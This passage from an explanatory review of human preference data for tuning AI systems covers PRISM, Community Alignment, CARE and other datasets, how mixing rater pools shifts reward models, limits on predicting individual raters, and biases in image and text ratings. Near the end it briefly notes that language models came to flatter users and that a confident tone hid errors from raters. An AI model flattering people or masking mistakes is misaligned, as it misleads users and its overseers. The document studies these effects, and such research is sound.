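Developers usually sample each answer separately. When the researchers did this, a set of four included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across models. If each answer independently has a chance p of being traditional, then

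$$1 - (1-p)^4 = 0.15,$$

which gives p ≈ 0.04. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help, because answers in different words can still express the same values.

The researchers instead asked for all the answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction doesn't mention any particular value, it raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. Asking for a list of jokes restores variety in a similar way.

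To test whether the wider range helps training, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the answer closest to a target value, such as traditional values, and tuned Llama models on its choices. With separately sampled answers, the tuned models expressed the target value better than the originals in only about half of comparisons, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated answers from one model, they did so in about 70% to 90%. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences, but not that people would like the resulting models.

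The researchers then used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same options. However, the answers may differ more from each other than those a chatbot would normally give, so raters' choices could show which values they lean towards but not how much those values matter in everyday use.

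### Country, topic and person in PRISM

PRISM covers many more countries with far fewer people in each. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific. They aimed for representative samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. All participants spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

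Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held six conversations, two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see. The researchers told the models to limit answers to 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less.

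The ranking of the 21 models depended on where participants lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 was four places lower in the United States. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in those open to any subject, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

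Some of these changes are probably noise. When Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the groups differed so much that the top ten models were hard to separate. The balanced sample behind the rankings had only 1,246 people, so a model's rank in a regional group could shift several places just because of who happened to take part.

Changes in rank also don't show how much of the variation in ratings comes from country, topic or individual taste. These are hard to separate in PRISM because participants wrote their own prompts. Americans asked about abortion more often than others did, so a model that handles the subject badly would get lower ratings from Americans even if everyone judged its answers alike. Comparing people who asked nearly the same question reduces this problem. One group of prompts, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven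 non-religious participants. Within such groups, people still preferred different answers, so topic alone can't explain the disagreement.

Demographic differences seem to depend on what researchers measure. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that PRISM participants preferred answers with a less human-like tone, with no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) found clearer demographic differences in which models people prefer. They had 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom compare 28 models and calculated how far a model's rank in one group typically differed from its overall rank.

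| Grouping | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked lower among older people in both the United States and the United Kingdom. In the United States, it ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second and tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in preference could move a model several places. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of varied samples they recommend.

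Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and found that people differed consistently in how much they rewarded certain features, especially length. But six conversations per person were too few to estimate these differences well. Adding personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared preferences improved them by 1.11 points.

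Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *PRISM-X*, for which they invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to compare four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The table shows how often participants chose each version's first answer as their favourite (chance is 25%).

| Version | Chosen first |
|---|---|
| Tuned on PRISM ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
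| Tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user, without PRISM tuning | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings, and the further gain from adapting to the individual was only borderline significant. The two tuned versions also wrote longer answers, which participants tended to favour. Training on pooled ratings may therefore have helped partly because the model learned a bias most participants shared.

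### How raters join, and in which language

Three other collections focus more on language or on the number of raters. In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers judge answers about their own culture. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a general training dataset from Nvidia.

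| Collection | Raters | Recruitment | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | Data-labelling platform, $28 to $90 an hour | 66% of comparisons not in English |
| PRISM | 1,500 born in 75 countries | Prolific, £9 an hour | 99% English |
| CARE | 2 Chinese, 2 Arab and 5 Japanese, plus 9 to check agreement | Native speakers who know the culture | Chinese, Arabic and Japanese |
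| compar:IA | Anonymous visitors | Unpaid, no account needed | 89% French |
| HelpSteer3 | More than 6,400 from 77 countries or regions | Two contractors | 20% of samples in 13 languages other than English |

CARE's raters scored answers from nine models for cultural appropriateness. Their agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.84 to 0.92, far above that for images in CulturalFrames. Many of CARE's questions concern proverbs, customs or well-known people and things, so raters could often agree because one answer was correct. Two raters also can't represent the tastes of the whole Arabic-speaking world.

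The ratings were still useful for training. After DPO on CARE, the average scores of all four models tested rose for all three cultures, and CARE worked better than general preference datasets with 3 to 17 times as many examples. But some models improved very little, such as Mistral 7B, whose average score on questions about Chinese culture rose from 3.53 to 3.61 out of 10. The study gives stronger evidence that native speakers supply missing knowledge than that countries differ in taste, because each group worked in its own language and no two groups rated the same answers.

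The French website, by contrast, had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 on questions that people chose to ask, but it records almost nothing about the voters. Its operators can't tell whether a voter is in Paris, Montreal or Dakar, or how many votes one person has cast. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and its operators expected a national digital skills course to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. The average preference could therefore shift towards that of students even if nobody's preferences changed.

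In HelpSteer3, multilingual raters more often called one answer only slightly better than the other, while raters of the general, science and coding prompts gave stronger verdicts. The multilingual raters came from a different contractor, so their milder verdicts may not reflect a cultural difference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the contractors trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced answers closer in quality.

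They also kept only the three ratings that agreed best for each pair of answers, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. Like HPSv3's screening, this can remove honest disagreement, so a dataset can have raters from 77 countries and still contain little of their disagreement.

### One reward model for a mixed pool

Suppose 60% of a pool of raters always prefer style A and 40% always prefer style B. If everyone rates equally often, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. The reward model has no information about who is asking, so it ranks A first for everyone, including the 40% who never chose it. Tuning then widens the gap. If the two styles were equally common before tuning and β is 0.1, the ideal generator uses style A in about 98% of its answers.

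Now suppose the raters come from two countries. In country X, 80% prefer A, and in country Y, 30% do. If a share x of the ratings comes from X, A wins

$$0.8x + 0.3(1-x) = 0.3 + 0.5x$$

of the comparisons. Changing the mix of countries can reverse the ranking, even though nobody's taste has changed.

| Ratings from country X | Comparisons won by A | Style ranked first | Answers in style A after tuning (β = 0.1) |
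|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | A | 98% |
| 40% | 50% | Tie | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | B | 12% |

Each rating counts equally, so raters who judge more pairs have more influence on the result. If 60% of raters come from country X but each rater from country Y judges three times as many pairs, Y supplies two-thirds of the ratings. B then wins 53% of comparisons, even though most raters prefer A.

A reward model can rank responses differently for different countries if the prompts from those countries differ. For example, it could learn that people who write in French prefer response B to response A. It can't learn such differences when everyone writes in English about the same subjects, so an English-only collection such as PRISM is a poor source for them.

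In a simulation using PRISM's ratings, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues drew panels of raters, gave everyone the model that the panel rated highest, and checked how well it suited different groups. Small panels more often chose a model that the wider population rated lower. If 60% of people prefer option A and 40% prefer option B, a random panel of ten has a 17% chance of a majority for B and a 20% chance of a tie. A panel of 100 has about a 2% chance of a majority for B.

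Panels of American men tended to choose models that suited other Americans less well. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that had slightly higher average ratings across the whole population but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

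One alternative is to train a separate reward model for each country, as *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does with PRISM. If country X has 60% of the users in the example, a single model that favours A satisfies 60% of all users. Separate models would give A to X and B to Y, and satisfy 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 76%. But if both countries were split 60/40 in favour of A, both models would favour A and satisfy only 60%. People's preferences on the two value scales in the five-country survey look more like this second case, so letting each user choose would probably help more than training a model for each country.

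## How well ratings can be predicted

A person's country is only a rough guide to their taste, and a reward model usually has no information about the rater. How well it can predict ratings depends on whether researchers want to know which of two images one person will choose, what share of people will choose each image, or whether a feature will raise or lower ratings that haven't been collected yet. If 60% of people prefer image A to image B, a model can predict that share exactly and still be wrong about 40% of individuals.

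### The ceiling set by disagreement

A model that is given the prompt and both images, but no information about the rater, has to make the same prediction for everyone. It is most accurate when it picks the image that most people prefer, but it is still wrong whenever the rater is in the minority. Researchers can estimate this maximum accuracy from how often two raters agree.

Suppose that in every pair a share p of raters, at least half, prefers the more popular image. Two random raters agree if both choose that image or both choose the other one, so their rate of agreement is

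$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If two raters agree on 70% of pairs, then 2p² − 2p + 0.3 = 0, and the larger solution is

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{0.4}}{2} \approx 0.82.$$

If two raters agree 70% of the time, the best possible predictor of one rater's choice is right about 82% of the time. It does better than the second rater because the second rater is sometimes in the minority too. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, applies the same reasoning to choices with three options, where agreement of 71.7% gives a maximum accuracy of 83.9%.

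Real pairs vary in difficulty. Wu and colleagues found that raters agree less when the two images come from generators of similar quality. In the most extreme case, raters would be unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%. Two raters would still agree 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, but the best predictor would also be right only 70% of the time.

Every other mixture falls between these two cases. Let u = 2p − 1 be the majority's lead in a pair. Agreement on that pair is (1 + u²)/2, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + u)/2. Overall agreement of 70% means that u² averages 0.4. Since u lies between 0 and 1, its average is between 0.4 and √0.4 (about 0.63), so the best possible accuracy overall is between 70% and 82%.

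The table shows the results of this calculation for measured rates of agreement. The rates for text come from *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), which collects them from earlier work, and the rates for images come from *ImageReward*, by Xu and colleagues.

| Ratings | Two raters agree | Ceiling for predicting one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Text summaries | 76% | 76% to 86% |
| Answers to general instructions | 73% | 73% to 84% |
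| ImageReward, between researchers | 71% | 71% to 83% |
| ImageReward, between paid annotators | 65% | 65% to 78% |

Agreement can look higher when people score one image at a time than when they choose between two. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three annotators scored each image on a five-point scale, and their scores differed by at most one point about 85% of the time. But two people whose scores are within a point of each other can still prefer different images, for example if one gives a pair of images a 3 and a 4 and the other gives them a 4 and a 3.

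A high ceiling also doesn't mean the ratings are good. If all raters favoured longer answers regardless of quality, they would agree more often and their choices would be easier to predict.

### Accuracy on two image datasets

The next table shows how often scoring models pick the image that the rater chose. The Pick-a-Pic figures come from *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025). The figures for the ImageReward data come from *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), except the aesthetic predictor's, which Xu and colleagues measured.

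| Scoring model | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward data |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| CLIP | 61.8% | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | 62.7% | 65.1% |
| HPSv2 | 64.8% | 65.7% |
| HPSv2.1 | 65.6% | not reported |
| HPSv3 | not reported | 66.8% |
| PickScore | 71.9% | 61.6% |

On the ImageReward data, the best models are right about as often as a second annotator would be. Their accuracy may be close to the highest possible or more than 10 percentage points below it, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty. The test is probably a little easier than the annotators' 65% agreement suggests, because Xu and colleagues took its prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers.

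More training data has not helped much. HPSv3 was trained on over a million pairs, while Su and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 120,000 ImageReward pairs and some extra examples, and it reached 66.3%. Extra data would be expected to help little near a ceiling, although HPSv3 may also have learned preferences that don't apply to this dataset.

PickScore shows how poorly accuracy can transfer between datasets. It leads by more than six points on Pick-a-Pic, which supplied its training data, but on the ImageReward data it falls behind ImageReward and both HPS models. Pick-a-Pic users chose by personal taste, while ImageReward's annotators followed a checklist, so the two groups could choose differently even if they had the same tastes. The datasets also differed in their people, prompts and image generators.

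The highest accuracy possible on Pick-a-Pic is unknown, because only the user who wrote the prompt judged the images. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it scored 70.5% on their measure that counts ties, compared with 68.0% for their friends and coworkers. Those people didn't know what the user had in mind. Even if they had, each person's guess would partly reflect their own taste, whereas a model trained on thousands of people's choices can learn what most of them prefer. On the same measure, the aesthetic predictor did no better than random guessing.

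These choices depend on more than one quality. In nearly half of the Pick-a-Pic pairs, the chosen image has a lower aesthetic score than the rejected one, and in about 40% it has a lower CLIP score, which estimates how well an image matches the prompt. In more than 70% of pairs, the chosen image scores lower on at least one of the two.

To get cleaner training data for their own reward model, the researchers tried removing pairs in which the scores contradicted the user's choice. The strictest filter kept about a fifth of the pairs, those in which the chosen image scored at least as high as the rejected one on aesthetics and on two measures of prompt match. The correlation between the reward model's preferences and the aesthetic predictor's rose from 0.13 to 0.49, so a filter meant to remove inconsistent choices also made the model score conventionally beautiful images higher.

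Models can also predict raters' choices without checking what the raters were asked to check. Su and colleagues gave reward models one image and two captions, such as one placing an object on the left and one placing it on the right. On one test of position, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward chose the correct caption only 50% to 52% of the time. HPSv3 scored 86%, but the model it started from scored 97% before preference training. Su and colleagues explain that in ordinary preference pairs, the more accurate image often looks better too, so a model can do well by judging only which image looks better.

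### Averages are easier to predict

A model that often misjudges individual choices can still rank generators well. ImageReward predicts only 65% of individual choices, but it put six generators in the same order as people did. Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore's win rates for nine generators had a correlation of 0.917 with people's. FID, an older measure that compares a set of generated images with real photographs, had a correlation of −0.900, so it tended to rank the generators in reverse.

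Random errors mostly cancel over many comparisons. Suppose people prefer generator A's image in 60% of pairs, and a scoring model picks the wrong image in a random 30% of pairs. The model gives A a win rate of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. Over 1,000 pairs the standard error is about 1.6 points, so A almost certainly still comes first.

Systematic errors do not cancel out over many comparisons. If the model overrates glossy images and generator B makes them, more comparisons only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The six generators in the ImageReward test also differed widely in quality. The best won 507 comparisons and the worst 74, so they were easier to rank correctly than closely matched generators would be.

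### Shared and private taste

Two people's ratings can differ because of stable differences in taste or momentary errors. Researchers can separate these causes only if the same person judges the same images twice. Suppose shared taste accounts for 30% of the variation in ratings, private taste for 40% and error for 30%. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.30, while one person's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.70. A general model can explain at most 30% of the variation in one person's ratings, but a model of that person could explain up to 70%.

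Averaging ratings across 20 people reduces the variation from private taste and error from 70 units to 3.5, while the 30 units from shared taste remain. Shared taste then accounts for about 90% of the variation in the averages, which helps explain why balance measures predicted average liking so well in the laboratory.

How much people's ratings agree depends on the subject of the picture. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed more about faces and landscapes than about architecture and artworks. A single reward model should therefore suit requests for portraits and scenery better than those for paintings, though the study did not use generated images.

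Taste in art is partly predictable. *Aesthetic preference for art can be predicted from a mixture of low- and high-level visual features* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2021) described paintings by simple properties such as colour and more abstract ones such as how dynamic they look. A weighted sum of these features predicted ratings of paintings that the researchers had not used to fit it, both within one person and across people. This is compatible with Vessel and colleagues' result, because a model can use shared taste to predict ratings better than chance even when most of the variation comes from individual taste.

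The best estimate of individual taste in generated images comes from Pick-a-Pic users with long histories. *Personalize at Test Time* scores each image on 50 visual dimensions and weights them separately for each user. This predicted 77.1% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 69.5% when all users shared one set of weights. The ceiling calculated earlier does not apply to the personalized predictions, because they depend on who is choosing.

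Some of this gain may come from recognising images rather than learning taste. In Pick-a-Pic, the winning image stays on screen for the next comparison, so neighbouring pairs often share an image as well as a prompt. Holding out individual pairs could therefore put the same image in both the training and test data, which can help personal weights more than shared ones.

The researchers also used the personal weights to guide Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5, given a profile of each user's earlier choices, chose the guided images over ordinary ones in 63% of comparisons. PickScore scored the guided images higher in only 48%, and the aesthetic predictor in 45%. The researchers did not ask the users which images they preferred. If the users would agree with GPT-5.5, general scores miss an improvement that matters to the individual.

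### Images from strong generators

Older scoring models do badly on a recent test with professional designers. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten designers in two groups of five compared posters, logos, social media posts and similar work from four generators released between December 2025 and February 2026. They judged the images on overall preference and on specific criteria such as colour harmony and typography.

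| Scoring model | Agreement with the majority of five designers |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 49.9% |
| PickScore | 52.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 54.3% |
| Six language models that process images | 50.9% to 53.9% |
| Small model trained on the designers' choices | 61.1% |

The designers often disagreed too. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. In a 4–1 split, six of the ten pairings of designers agree, and in a 3–2 split, four do. Two designers chosen at random therefore agreed 58% of the time (0.173 + 0.361 × 0.6 + 0.466 × 0.4). If all pairs were equally hard, the best predictor of a single designer would be right 69% of the time.

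The majority view of five raters is easier to predict, because individual differences partly cancel out. Under the same assumption, an ideal predictor would match it about 83% of the time. Disagreement among raters therefore can't by itself explain scores of 50% to 54%.

Zhu and colleagues report a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as one designer's accuracy against the other four. But their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority, so five people choosing by coin toss would score about 69%. The true accuracy against the other four must be lower than 74.1%.

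When judging graphic designs, designers agreed least often about colour harmony (about 55%) and most often about whether the requested text appeared correctly (about 61%). Zhu and colleagues' comparisons with other datasets imply that two people agree at a similar rate, about 57%, when choosing between kinds of sushi, and on about 61% of choices between films and 65% of choices between images from the four best generators in the HPD test set.

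Newer generators may not be the main reason the older models failed, because the test also replaced ordinary raters with designers and general images with graphic design. To isolate the effect of the generators, researchers would need to compare old and new images using the same kinds of raters and prompts.

Another difficulty is that scores for strong generators can fall within a narrow range. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) scored 307,772 images from four such generators. The generators' average PickScores ranged only from 0.887 to 0.907, and the standard deviation for each generator was less than 5% of its average. For GenEval 2, which checks whether the requested objects, numbers and positions are correct, the standard deviation was 18% to 23% of the average. When two images answered the same prompt, PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked them in the same order only 53% to 57% of the time.

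Yu and Lu conclude that preference scores provide almost no useful signal for reinforcement learning. The narrow range of the scores is weak evidence for this on its own, because methods such as GRPO divide each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 therefore produce almost the same training signal as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A narrow range does harm if the remaining differences are mostly errors in the reward model. Low agreement with GenEval 2 doesn't show that they are mostly errors, since raters may prefer an image for reasons other than its accuracy. Yu and Lu did not compare the scores with human choices between the same images.

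A reward model can be correct to give two images similar scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small gap in reward implies that raters will be almost evenly divided, which is likely when both images are good. As generators improve and become more alike, raters may agree less, and the highest accuracy possible in predicting their choices may fall.

### Which biases psychology predicted

A reward model learns a bias only after raters have expressed it. Psychology can sometimes predict the direction of a bias beforehand, but researchers discovered several of the largest only by looking at the ratings or at tuned models.

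| Feature | Expectation from psychology | What researchers found in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive faces | Preferred | Preferred, even when people judged fidelity |
| Confident tone | More convincing | Raters noticed fewer errors |
| Typical text | Preferred | A small preference in most datasets, which may partly reflect quality |
| Symmetrical images | Preferred, except for subjects such as landscapes | No direct test with generated images |
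| Long answers | Reasons for either direction | Usually preferred |
| Lists and bold text | No specific prediction | Usually preferred |
| Jokes and informality | No general prediction | Preferred in some datasets and disliked in others |

The clearest successful prediction is that raters prefer attractive faces. Psychologists had long known that people credit attractive faces with other good qualities, and Mannering and colleagues tested for this preference. Hosking and colleagues also suspected in advance that a confident tone would hide mistakes.

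Typicality bias is a less certain case. Zhang and colleagues used research on mere exposure and processing fluency to predict the bias's direction before they estimated it in preference data. But they were trying to explain a loss of variety that people had already noticed, and explaining a known result is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting it. Similarly, researchers looked in preference data for a bias towards agreeing with the user after models had started to flatter people.

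Psychology can easily explain a preference for either long or short answers after the fact. A long answer can look more thorough, but a short one takes less effort to read, so processing fluency would favour it. Fluency also suggests that people should prefer simple wording, but the experiments on jargon and complex language gave mixed results.

Researchers found the effect of formatting through leaderboards and regressions, and found some preferences only by using software that proposed features nobody had listed. Searching existing ratings can therefore reveal biases that no theory predicted, along with patterns that are probably not biases, such as the apparent dislike of sustainability.
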